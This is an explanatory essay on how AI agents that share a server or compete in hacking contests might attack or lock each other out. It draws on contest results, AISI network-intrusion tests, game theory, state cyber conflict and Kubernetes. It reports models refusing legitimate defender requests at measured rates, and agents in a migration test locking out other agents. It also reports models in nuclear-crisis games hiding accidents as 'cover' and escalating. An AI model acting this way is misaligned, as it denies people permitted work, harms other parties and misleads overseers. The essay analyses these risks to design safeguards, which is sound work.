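Wikipedia's bots could undo each other's edits, but their clashes stayed small because an ordinary bot could not lock another one out. Teams can do much more to each other in attack-and-defense security contests, where each protects its own computer while trying to break into its opponent's. The scores help show how hard it is for an agent to keep a stranger out of a machine. They are less useful for predicting what happens between two agents that already have administrator rights on the same server, where striking first matters far more.

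### A ratio of costs

*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If an army spends $1 billion on holding a border and an invader would need to spend $3 billion to break through, the ratio is 3 and defense has the advantage. On a server, the equivalent of territory is control of the machine or its data.

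Glaser and Kaufmann assume that both sides use their forces as well as they can, which is hard to assume about software. Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, argues that the costs of attack and defense depend mainly on skill and on how well an organization manages complicated technology. The balance therefore exists only between particular opponents, and a general claim that "cyberspace favors offense" means little. In Slayton's view, attackers have done well largely because defenders manage their systems badly and attackers usually have simpler goals. Stuxnet, the malicious code that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, very likely cost its makers much more than it cost Iran. But both sides probably valued the stakes at about a hundred times what they spent, so the relative costs may have had little influence on the decision to attack.

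Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that growing investment by both sides can favor attack at first and defense later. For example, when both armies are small, the defender can't guard the whole border, so the invader can find a gap. Once the defender has enough troops to cover the border, the invader no longer has a gap to use.

The same can happen when two sides search a program for flaws. Suppose it has 10 unknown flaws, and that the attacker and the defender each have the same chance, *q*, of finding any one of them. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed, which happens with probability

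1 − (1 − *q*(1 − *q*))¹⁰.

When both agents search lightly, the attacker gets in 39 percent of the time if *q* is 5 percent and 94 percent of the time if *q* is 50 percent. If *q* is 99 percent, the attacker gets in 9 percent of the time, because the defender has already repaired nearly everything the attacker finds.

Attackers and defenders can both now pay for AI agents to search for vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave 45 agents a virtual machine each and a shared forum, and asked them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent made the final decisions. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, such groups found about as many vulnerabilities as agents working alone, after adjusting for how much text the models processed. For this task, the amount of searching seems to have mattered more than how the agents were organized.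 But nobody knows how close most software is to the point where more searching starts to help the defender.

### Twenty-three matches between teams of agents

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports a side-by-side test of attack and defense in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a website where people practice hacking. In each match, two teams received identical Linux machines with security flaws. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running on Claude Sonnet 4. The attacker knew only the address of the opponent's machine, while the defender had the root password for its own. Throughout each 15-minute match, the website checked whether the machines' services still worked.

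The 23 matches gave 46 team results.

| What the team achieved | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Broke into the opponent's machine** | 13 | 28.3% |
| **Found a flaw in its own machine** | 28 | 60.9% |
| **Repaired at least one flaw** | 25 | 54.3% |
| **Repaired a flaw and kept all services running** | 11 | 23.9% |
| **Did both and suffered no break-in** | 7 | 15.2% |

When repairing any flaw counted as success, defense succeeded 54.3 percent of the time and attack 28.3 percent. If the two jobs were equally hard, a gap that wide would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time. When the defender also had to keep its services running, attack was ahead by 4.3 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily explain.

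Balassone and colleagues describe this as near-parity, but 46 results are too few to establish that. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from a 14-point advantage for defense to a 22-point advantage for attack. The last row of the table understates how often defenders stayed safe, because it counts only teams that repaired something. In the match records, 18 of the 46 teams kept full service and suffered no break-in, and 11 of those 18 had repaired nothing. Whether attack or defense looks easier depends on what a defender has to do, since attackers succeeded 28 percent of the time and defenders 54, 39, 24 or 15 percent, depending on the requirement.

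The lost uptime is the most relevant result for shared servers. Defending agents often interrupted their own services by changing settings unrelated to any flaw, such as those for remote logins. Sometimes a person had to redirect them. In one match, both teams repaired a flaw and neither got into the other's machine, yet they scored 0 and 50 out of 200 for uptime. Uptime alone decided eight of the 11 matches that had a winner. If other agents had been using those machines, the repairs would have cut them off, and they might well have suspected an attack.

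Fifteen minutes is a short time for an attack with several stages, and only one team gained root on its opponent's machine. Claude Sonnet 4 is also far weaker than today's models, so the percentages are out of date. But the result still depends on whether a defense must leave the service usable.

Later contests have varied the opponents. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) set different models against each other in 20-minute matches across ten machines, which is closer to Slayton's view of the balance as a relation between particular parties. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Cybersecurity AI*, argued that agents had already mastered contests of fixed puzzles and that organizers should switch to attack and defense. In March 2026, two Anthropic research fellows entered a team of 30 to 40 Claude agents in a regional college competition.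 According to *When the Swarm Met the Swarm* (2026), an account by one of the human attackers, the agents defended the same infrastructure as the student teams for two days and handled the same business requests.

Dreadnode, a security company, ran a longer contest between two teams of agents on a simulated company network. The defenders could read logs and propose repairs but could not carry them out. At first they fell behind, because a model that reasoned for two or three minutes returned an answer about a stage of the attack that was already over. In one demonstration the attackers took control of a whole section of the network in under seven minutes. The defenders then rewrote their own instructions and tools over six rounds, and their average score on attacks they had not practiced against rose from 54 to 72 percent. Better organization improved the defense, which supports Slayton's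 argument. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026) also credits Dreadnode with finding that models whose permissions are too loose may alter code to defeat competing systems.

### A hardened network with nobody on guard

The best recent evidence on attack comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attacks on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

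OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run. The two newer models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks.

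Comparing $168 with five months of specialist work does not give Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio, so it does not show that attack is overwhelmingly cheaper. The $168 covers using the model but not developing it, while a company can reuse one secure design for years against many attackers. The network also had only part of a normal defense. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

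The missing security team could matter a great deal. An attack that lasts 15 hours gives defenders many chances to notice it, and Microsoft's software isolated a computer at QNET about two minutes after first detecting an intruder. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the AI security company Irregular, suggests that defenders would sometimes notice the model. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all of Irregular's simulated network attack exercises but only 52 percent of its evasion exercises, compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also found that the model could not compromise fully hardened targets. AISI's setup error might explain why the attack on its hardened network succeeded, or the two organizations may have set different standards for hardening.

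*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that agents built for attack act more independently than agents built for defense, which often have to wait for human approval. The wait slows defenders regardless of their skill, so a contest in which both sides can act freely overstates how well the defenders that companies use would perform.

### Models that refuse to help defenders

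A defender's own model may also refuse to help. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests from a US college competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2 percent of them, counting vague answers as refusals. The rate reached 34.3 percent for analyzing malicious software and 43.8 percent for system hardening, which means closing off ways into a machine. The models refused no requests for help reading logs.

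Saying that the work was authorized made the models more likely to refuse. They refused 21.8 percent of requests that mentioned authorization and 11.6 percent of those that did not. Students may have mentioned authorization mainly when they had a sensitive request, which could explain some of the gap. But when Campbell and colleagues removed the authorization from the same requests, refusals fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. One possible explanation is that attackers often falsely claim permission, so the models had learned to associate the claim with attacks.

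The three models in the study date from 2024, so their refusal rates are weak evidence about current models. Models were still refusing defenders in July 2026, when commercial models would not analyze the attack on Hugging Face for the company. OpenAI has since made its models stricter. In a test of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also sets a tighter limit for accounts it considers risky. The test figures do not show how often the models refuse legitimate defenders.

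Such refusals could make a security dilemma worse. Hardening one's own machine is usually a defense that threatens nobody. A model might refuse to do that but agree to disable a stranger's account, because this takes an ordinary administrative command with no alarming words. The agent would then lose its safer option. Nobody in the college competition tested that choice, so this is only a plausible risk.

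### When both agents already have root

All these contests measure how hard it is to break in from outside. In Anthropic's migration test, each agent had root on the same server from the beginning, so that situation has a separate offense-defense balance.

| | Breaking in from outside | Both parties already have root |
|---|---|---|
| **What an attacker needs** | A flaw and a way to exploit it | A decision to act |
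| **Time to win** | Minutes to days | Seconds |
| **What protects the defender** | Repairs, monitoring, quick response | Acting first, or safeguards outside the machine |
| **Effect of more skill on both sides** | May help defense in the end | Small, since the attack is already easy |

As the migration test showed, an agent with root can end the contest with a few commands. But if those commands leave the other agent with an open session, that agent can retaliate. An agent that decides to attack therefore has a reason to cut off all of the other's access, which makes a mistaken lockout more harmful.

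In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling explained how the advantage of attacking first can lead two parties to fight when both would rather not. He imagines a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be content for the burglar to leave. But whoever shoots first probably survives, so the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he expects the burglar to think so. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, and it can lead to shooting even if neither man wishes to harm the other.

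Giving both sides equal power does not make a standoff stable. Schelling observed that the revolver, the "equalizer" of the Old West, allowed either man to kill the other but did not ensure that both would die. A standoff is more stable when each side can survive the first shot and still respond, because this removes the reward for shooting first. Two agents with root on the same machine are in the same position as the two men, since either can disable the other before it responds.

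### The threshold when a lockout is costlier

In the basic game, an agent that held back while the other locked it out received 0. Suppose that it now receives −4, because the other agent can also delete its work or leave a live service broken. The other payoffs stay the same, so locking out is still worth 1 + 2*p*, where *p* is the chance that the other agent holds back. Holding back is now worth 4*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 8*p* − 4, so it is the better choice only when

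8*p* − 4 > 1 + 2*p*, or *p* > 5/6.

The threshold for restraint has risen from 50 percent to about 83 percent, although neither agent has become greedier.

The change matters for an agent that updates its beliefs as in the earlier example. There, one lockout raised the agent's estimated probability that the other party was hostile from 5 to 14 percent, and a second raised it to 32 percent. Suppose the agent regains access each time and expects a harmless party always to hold back.

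| | After one lockout | After two lockouts |
|---|---|---|
| **Estimate that the other party is hostile** | 14% | 32% |
| **Chance that it holds back** | 86% | 68% |
| **Value of locking it out** | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| **Value of restraint when a lockout leaves the agent with 0** | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| **Value of restraint when a lockout leaves the agent with −4** | 2.9 | 1.4 |

The agent holds back after both lockouts if the threshold is 1/2. If the threshold is 5/6, it holds back after the first lockout but strikes after the second, even though it still thinks the other party is probably harmless. The agent's evidence and aims are the same in both cases, and only the consequences of being wrong differ.

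Schelling's reciprocal fear can easily reverse even the first decision. The 86 percent chance of restraint is only slightly above the threshold, and it assumes that a harmless party never strikes out of fear. If the agent thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a harmless party would do so, the overall chance of restraint falls to 82 percent and the agent strikes. At the old threshold of 1/2, the agent would have held back unless the chance of a harmless party striking exceeded 42 percent. The other party faces the same calculation, so each agent has good reason to worry that the other will strike out of fear.

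### Design choices that lower the threshold

The people who run a server can change these payoffs. If *x* is what an agent receives when it holds back and the other locks it out, and the rest of the table stays the same, restraint is the better choice when

*p* > (1 − *x*)/(2 − *x*).

Anything that makes a lockout less damaging raises *x* and lowers the threshold. A backup that protects the agent's work might bring *x* from −4 back to 0, and the threshold from 5/6 to 1/2. If the owner can also restore the agent's access within minutes, the threshold might fall to 1/3, as it did in the basic game when *x* was 0.5. The agent that was locked out twice would then be far from striking. Quick restoration also limits the first striker's advantage to a few minutes.

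Both measures have to be out of the agents' reach. An agent with root can delete a backup stored on the same machine or switch off the program that restores accounts. The owner can prevent this by keeping the backups under a separate login and restoring access through the cloud provider's controls, which an agent with root on the server cannot change. The agents also need to know about both measures. An agent that does not know about the backup will act as though a lockout would destroy everything, much as European governments in 1914 had strong defenses but acted as if they did not.

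Separate accounts without root go further, because one agent can no longer disable another with a single command. It must instead find a flaw in the operating system, as an outsider would. AISI's result suggests that this is possible for a strong model. But an agent is much less likely to begin an attack in a moment of alarm if the attack takes hours of deliberate work, and the owner has more time to notice it.

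Security specialists already want tighter permissions for other reasons. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, who ranked rules for what agents may do to their surroundings third in importance among priorities for AI security. The paper discloses that some of its authors have companies that could profit from its recommendations. The ranking shows what experts think needs work and does not measure how well such rules prevent fights. (Records of which agent owns a file or setting can also help, as Kubernetes shows.)

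The most direct defense against a surprise attack is to delay revocations. Suppose the server waits 15 minutes before disabling any administrator's account, but immediately notifies both that administrator and the owner. The target then has time to save its work and explain itself. Acting first gains an agent little, because the target can file its own revocation, which is also delayed, and the owner can see both pending requests and cancel them.

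But a real intruder gets the same 15 minutes. In Balassone and colleagues' matches, that was long enough for 13 of 46 teams to break into a machine from outside, and Dreadnode's attackers needed less than half that time to take over part of a network, so delaying every protective step would be dangerous. The owner could let an agent pause another's processes immediately and apply the delay only to steps that remove administrator rights or delete data. A suspected intruder could then do little during the wait, and an innocent agent would still have its work and its account afterward. The program that enforces the pause would need to run outside the server, for the same reason as the backups.

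### Can anyone measure the balance well enough?

Critics of offense-defense theory have long argued that the balance is too vague to measure, and several findings about AI agents support them. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of the Zero Energy range, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." One model failed every attempt on it, but its successors succeeded in every completed run, so a measurement could be obsolete within months. Balassone and colleagues' results changed with the definition of a successful defense. The Cooperative AI Foundation says that current tests do not measure what groups of agents can do or tend to do. If Slayton is right that the balance depends on the particular parties, a designer who cannot predict which agents will share a server cannot measure it in advance.

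Glaser and Kaufmann replied that military planners already make such estimates whenever they work out whether an attack would succeed. Their argument is only partly convincing for break-ins from outside, because AISI's specialists badly misjudged their own network. It is much stronger for agents that share a server, because the owner can look up which accounts have root, check whether a backup exists, and disable an account in a drill to time how long it takes to restore. The owner can do all this without forecasting how skilled the next model will be, since even a weak model can type the command that locks out an account.

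The direction of the effect does not depend on the exact payoffs either. In the formula above, the threshold falls as *x* rises, for any *x* below 1. The −4 and the 0.5 are invented, and a real agent may not compare expected payoffs so neatly, but a designer can know that a protected backup makes restraint safer without knowing the true numbers. The numbers do matter when two aims conflict, as they do in choosing the length of a delay. Fifteen minutes might be too long on a hospital's network but too short to be useful on a research server that nobody checks at weekends.

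Researchers could obtain some of the missing numbers by repeating Anthropic's migration test with the same conflicting instructions. They could give some groups of agents a backup the agents cannot delete, others a delay on revocations, and others neither. If Schelling's argument applies to AI agents, those that know they have a protected backup should lock each other out less often, while a backup they don't know about should have no effect.

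## States that break into each other's networks for defense

In the hacking contests, agents entered the other team's machine to attack it, but governments also enter foreign networks to protect their own. Buchanan argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that two states that don't trust each other will often both think it wise to break in, even if neither means the other harm. Each may then discover the other's intruders and fear an attack. Later research suggests that he was right about the fear, but that the escalation spirals he warned of have been rare so far.

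### Why a defender breaks in

A country can build a missile at home and launch it when a war begins, but a cyberattack on a particular system usually takes preparation inside that system. The attackers have to get in, study how it works and write code to suit it. A government that wants to be able to switch off an enemy's air defenses must therefore break in during peacetime, even if it wants the ability only as a deterrent. *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace* (Kello, 2017), a review of Buchanan's book, gives the example of Nitro Zeus, an American contingency plan. American hackers entered Iran's financial, transport and air defense systems in case talks over its nuclear program failed.

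Defenders also have a reason to break into other states' networks, because a cyberattack is much easier to block if they know about it beforehand. In the 2000s the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying for the United States, broke into computers that Chinese operators were using to launch intrusions. According to Buchanan, it found information about the operators, their tools, their past victims and their intended targets. The United States used this information to guide its own defenses. In Defense One's interview *Writing the Rules of Cyberwar*, Buchanan wondered whether the Chinese would have recognized the intrusion as defensive if they had discovered it.

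Preparing an attack, planning for a possible war and watching another state's hackers all begin with the same kind of break-in, so the victim learns what the intruder could do but almost nothing about what it wants. The attacks that erased computers at Aramco and Sony needed no more access than a defensive intrusion provides, and an intruder who came only to watch can decide to do damage later.

Kello points out another difference from older rivalries. A satellite can follow an enemy's troops even if their purpose is unknown, but a state can learn about another's cyber weapons only by breaking in. A state that doesn't know what weapons its rival has therefore has a reason to intrude.

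An agent does something similar on a small scale when it reads another agent's private files to find out what the other is planning. But the owner of a shared server can tell each agent what the others are there to do.

### How governments interpreted intrusions

American officials twice thought intrusions in the 1990s were more hostile than they were. In 1998, during a period of tension with Iraq, intruders broke into US military computers, and officials feared that Iraq was trying to delay American deployments. Investigators eventually traced the intrusion, known as Solar Sunrise, to three teenagers. In another case, known as Moonlight Maze, Russian spies copied unclassified material from many American networks. This was only espionage, but Richard Clarke, a senior security official, called it pre-war reconnaissance, and the deputy secretary of defense told Congress that the country was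 in the middle of a cyber war.

These cases support Buchanan's claim about misinterpretation, but neither led to a war. One reason may be that a government can remove intruders without knowing why they broke in. When a journalist asked Defense Secretary Ash Carter what a group of Russian intruders had wanted, he essentially said he did not know, but that getting them out quickly was a priority. Expelling a foreign spy from one's own network does not threaten the spy's country, whereas breaking into that country's network in return does. Agents on a shared server lack this safe first step, since an agent they don't recognize may have a right to be there.

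Kello mainly criticizes Buchanan for concentrating on states and neglecting private hackers, who were prominent in the cyberattacks on Estonia and Georgia. Buchanan recognized that they make it harder to identify an attacker and to send clear signals in a crisis, and he cited the three teenagers himself. The criticism probably strengthens Buchanan's argument, because a state that may be wrong about who broke in, as well as why, has even more ways to retaliate against someone harmless. The mathematics agents that blamed a keyword filter for their neighbors' kills made this kind of error.

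Buchanan offered remedies but doubted that they would be enough. Arms control depends on inspectors counting weapons, which they cannot do with code. Davis's review, also titled *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, lists Buchanan's more practical advice, which includes better basic defenses, one-sided steps that show an interest in stability, and a public statement of how a country will respond to serious intrusions. Better basic defenses would do the most to address the cause. As Buchanan told Defense One, a state whose firewalls stopped every intrusion would not need to spy on Chinese hackers to protect itself.

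### Few of the predicted spirals

Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness examined cyber incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2014. Rivals tended to respond only to the less severe incidents, and their responses were usually within one step of the original incident on the researchers' severity scale. In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), a Cato Institute paper, Valeriano and Jensen extended the data to 2016 and found that attacks neither provoked further attacks nor deterred them.

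Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) surveyed the American public to test whether people react to an attack's damage or to the weapon used. Schneider's slides for the research company NSI (2018) describe nine versions of an attack on a US power plant, which varied the weapon (cyber, conventional or nuclear) and the damage (from economic loss to deaths). People were far more reluctant to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack that did the same harm. Kreps and Schneider call this gap a firebreak, after the cleared strips that stop a forest fire from spreading.

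Jensen and Valeriano concluded from simulations and surveys that cyber operations give leaders an "offramp" from a crisis (*What do we know about cyber escalation?*, 2019). The clearest real example came in June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone. President Trump called off airstrikes at the last minute because they might have killed about 150 people. He instead approved an operation against Iranian computer systems, and Iran did not respond with violence.

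By October 2019, Schneider saw an emerging consensus that cyberattacks are not unusually likely to escalate conflicts, according to *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought* (Marks, 2019). *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (Lonergan and Lonergan, 2023) largely agrees, but *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation* (Healey and Singh, 2025) still describes the question as one of the most debated in the field.

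Beckerman (2022) goes furthest in *Is there a cyber security dilemma?*, concluding that there is not. She argues that states arm against capabilities they can compare, whereas a cyberattack does not reveal the full extent of a rival's capabilities or aims. Her main case is Shamoon, the 2012 attack on Saudi Arabia's oil company Aramco. Iran and Saudi Arabia were already rivals fighting through proxies, yet the attack led to no military exchange. The one exception she allows is an operation aimed at a leader's political survival, which might provoke an unexpectedly strong response.

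Most of this research is about whether conflict in computer networks leads to physical attacks. Beckerman explicitly leaves out escalation within networks, such as from spying to sabotage. That is sensible for studying the risk of war, but agents on a shared server have no physical weapons, so their conflict takes place entirely within the network. The incident data are more relevant to them because researchers use the data to compare one cyber operation with the next. However, the data are incomplete because researchers cannot count retaliation that both governments keep secret.

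### When the calm could fail

Jervis returned to the security dilemma four decades after his original essay. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, accept that cyber operations have so far worked as a pressure release, but they attribute much of this to the fairly peaceful decades after the Cold War. They describe three ways it could end:

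- A cyber conflict could grow until it sparks a wider crisis.
- A crisis with some other cause could make governments willing to use cyber weapons they had held back.
- In a severe crisis, the features that normally calm a conflict could start to encourage an early attack.

They call the last of these the escalation inversion. A secret flaw in an enemy's software is useful only until the enemy fixes it, so a government that expects war has a reason to use it now. A cyberattack also seems a mild way to begin a conflict, because it may kill nobody and its effects can be undone. Healey and Jervis therefore read the survey by Kreps and Schneider as a warning that an adversary may be more tempted to try a cyberattack if Americans would not take it very seriously.

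Healey and Jervis compare 1988, 1998, 2008 and 2018 to argue that conflict within networks is already growing. The Pentagon's central cyber force had nobody in 1988, 25 people in 1998, and at least 6,200 by 2018. Everything involving computers grew in those years, but Healey and Jervis reply that governments also became bolder with old techniques. Chinese hackers broke into both US presidential campaigns in 2008 and kept what they found to themselves, while in 2016 Russia published the emails it stole. This is a fair reply, although comparing four years cannot show that each side's moves caused the other's.

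Since 2018 the US military has followed a policy of "persistent engagement", continually disrupting adversaries' cyber operations. Its supporters expected rivals to learn through repeated contact which behavior the other side would tolerate. *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (Healey and Snyder, 2026) finds no obvious reduction in hostile activity after eight years. It argues that this kind of bargaining fails when each side considers its own moves acceptable and the other's treacherous. For example, according to US intelligence, Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 election partly because he believed the United States was behind the leak of the Panama Papers, a set of embarrassing financial records.

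The lack of a reduction does not show that the policy made things worse, since attacks might have increased even more without it. But Healey and Snyder also describe a different approach, in which sustained political pressure from the Obama administration after 2013 led China to cut back its theft of commercial secrets drastically. American officials had said openly what they objected to, which a counterattack does not do. Schneider's slides report a similar weakness in war games, where cyber operations made poor signals because players found it hard to link them to their effects.

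Optimists and pessimists agree most closely about nuclear weapons. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, warns that a state could mistake spying on its nuclear systems for an attack on them and feel pressure to use its weapons before it loses them. Lonergan and Lonergan make their main exception for the same systems. In terms of the basic game, the loss from being attacked first would be so large that even a small doubt can favor striking.

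### Which reasons for restraint apply to agents

Several of the reasons researchers give for the calm between states depend on cyber operations being slow and people making the decisions. The middle column of the table draws mainly on Lonergan and Lonergan and on earlier work by Erica Lonergan (then Borghard) that Healey and Jervis summarize. The right-hand column applies these reasons to agents that decide in seconds.

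| Reason for restraint | Between states | Between agents on a shared server |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow preparation** | An attack may not be ready when a crisis begins | Disappears if the agents already have root |
| **Weapons that work once** | Using a flaw reveals it, and the victim repairs it | Disappears, because an ordinary command disables an account |
| **Reversible effects** | The victim can recover without bloodshed | Remains if the owner has protected backups and can restore access |
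| **Secrecy** | Leaders can deny or ignore an attack | Mostly disappears, since agents have no public to satisfy |
| **Value of spying** | An attack may cost a state its view into the network | Rarely applies |
| **Human deliberation** | A leader can call off a response | Remains only if the software makes agents wait for a person |

Secrecy may do harm among agents. An Atlantic Council analysis by Erica Lonergan suggests that deniability makes it easier for governments to let a crisis pass. An agent that does not know who stopped its process does not get this benefit, because it still has to finish its task, and it may blame the wrong party.

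Speed matters even if agents are no more aggressive than governments. Suppose each side answers the other's last move with one *k* times as severe, so that *n* moves change the severity by a factor of *k*ⁿ. If *k* is 0.8, twelve moves reduce the severity to 7 percent of its original level. If *k* is 1.1, twelve moves triple it and sixty multiply it by about 300. Sixty moves would take five years between states that make one move a month, which gives diplomats and voters plenty of time to object, but only ten minutes between agents that make one every ten seconds. The finding that states usually respond within one step of the original incident is consistent with both values of *k*, so it doesn't show which is right.

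In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva describe how such a spiral might begin. Two states deploy agents, one to attack networks and the other to defend them. The attacking agent learns that more aggressive attacks are more successful, while the defending agent learns that active defense protects its network better than passive defense. Without human oversight and rules for managing escalation, both could end up launching cyberattacks with consequences outside the network.

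This scenario is hypothetical, and the essay reports no experiment in which agents learned to behave this way. Whether agents would learn it probably depends on how developers train them. A defending agent has a reason to attack the source of intrusions if it is rewarded for each one it prevents and not penalized for damaging other people's machines. An agent with no access rights outside its own network will find it much harder to learn to attack. The essay's closest precedent is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another contributed to a 15-minute fall in the US stock market that cost about $1 trillion. The crash shows how quickly automated reactions can build up, although the trading programs were not protecting themselves from each other.

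Boulanin and colleagues want neutral environments for testing how agents from different companies interact, because no existing framework requires companies to run such tests. Anthropic's migration test, for example, did not test different models together.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides some evidence on how different companies' models treat each other as adversaries. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played every rival six times and a copy of itself once. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one they announced. They chose at the same time from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear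 war.

Both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95 percent of the games, the figure in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). Payne also reports that tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons for military targets, were used in 95 percent of games. This second figure may be too high because it appears to count every choice from a limited strike upward, including two more extreme options in which a player threatens cities but fires nothing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times a random accident in the game turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

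No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Nuclear strikes and the most extreme threats made an opponent back down in only 4 of 28 cases.

The scoring explains part of this. Whichever side escalated further in a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that wanted to win therefore had good reason to escalate against a restrained opponent, which is how a greedy player behaves in the basic game. The instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, both models were told that the side that struck first would probably survive, while the side that hesitated faced annihilation. So the rates are poor evidence of how often models would escalate if they could all succeed by holding back.

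The differences between games are more informative, because the scoring was the same in all of them. In a scenario about keeping allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond the mildest nuclear signal. But GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not be the whole cause. Still, tests of how agents share a server should include some runs with deadlines, since a model that avoids escalating in an open-ended test may escalate when time is short.

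Recognizing a security dilemma did not always lead a model to de-escalate. In one game Claude recognized "a classic security dilemma spiral", in which each side was mistaking defensive preparations for offensive ones, and it de-escalated. In another it described an extremely dangerous spiral and then ordered multiple nuclear strikes, because backing down would look weak. The models had deliberated at length, writing about 780,000 words of reasoning in total. Even an agent with more time to think should therefore have to wait for a person who can overrule it.

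According to a critique in War on the Rocks (2026), games played only by language models reveal little about nuclear conflicts that people control. This objection matters less for shared servers, where language models do make the decisions. The setting is a larger problem, because the models played heads of state with hostile biographies and had no real system to damage or repair. Payne also cautions that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding. An earlier simulation by Rivera and colleagues came a little closer to networks, since one version began with a cyberattack (Stanford HAI), but its agents also played countries.

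Accidents are the part of Payne's study most relevant to mistaken lockouts. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with a more severe one. Only that model knew the change was an accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and opponents treated them as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, for example, GPT-5.2 concluded that Claude had a "consistent escalation bias". Payne sees this as the fundamental attribution error, the human habit of explaining other people's behavior by their character and overlooking their circumstances.

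An opponent that assumed Claude had exceeded its announced intention on purpose would usually have been right. Claude did so in 70 percent of its mid-level actions, which included the less extreme nuclear options. Even at the highest accident rate, accidents could explain only about a fifth of those cases (15 out of 70).

The models that had the accidents could have corrected the mistake. They received private notice of what had happened and a prompt to consider telling the opponent, but none ever did. Claude reasoned that an accident might provide "cover" for a deliberate nuclear move. Silence made sense under the scoring, because the accident had already gained territory and admitting it would not have gained any more. An agent that locks out a colleague by mistake usually has nothing to gain by hiding it, and many of the agents in Anthropic's migration test did explain themselves.

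## How Kubernetes stops controllers from overwriting each other

Unlike rival governments, programs on a shared computer system can have an authority above them that blocks a hostile move before it takes effect. Kubernetes, widely used software that runs programs across many machines, can reject a change to a setting that someone else manages and report the conflict, without removing either party's account.

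Controllers do most of the work in Kubernetes. Each is a program that manages one aspect of the system. The official documentation page *Controllers* compares a controller to a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature and turns the heating on or off until it matches the set temperature. A controller compares what is running with a desired state, such as "run four copies of the web server", and starts or stops programs until the two match. It repeats this check for as long as it runs.

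### Two controllers with different targets

This works badly when two controllers have different targets for the same setting. The usual example is the number of copies of a program. An autoscaler adjusts that number to match demand, while a deployment tool sets it to the value in a configuration file.

By default the autoscaler acts every 15 seconds. According to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, it calculates

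desired copies = current copies × (measured load ÷ target load), rounded up.

Suppose the file specifies four copies, each copy is using 100 percent of the processor time reserved for it, and the autoscaler's target is 50 percent. The autoscaler calculates that the service needs 4 × 100/50 = 8 copies, so it starts four more, and the load on each falls to 50 percent. Then the deployment tool applies its file again and shuts four copies down. The load returns to 100 percent, and the autoscaler starts four more. If the tool applies the file every three minutes, the service loses half its copies 20 times an hour, although both controllers are working correctly. The documentation calls this "thrashing or flapping".

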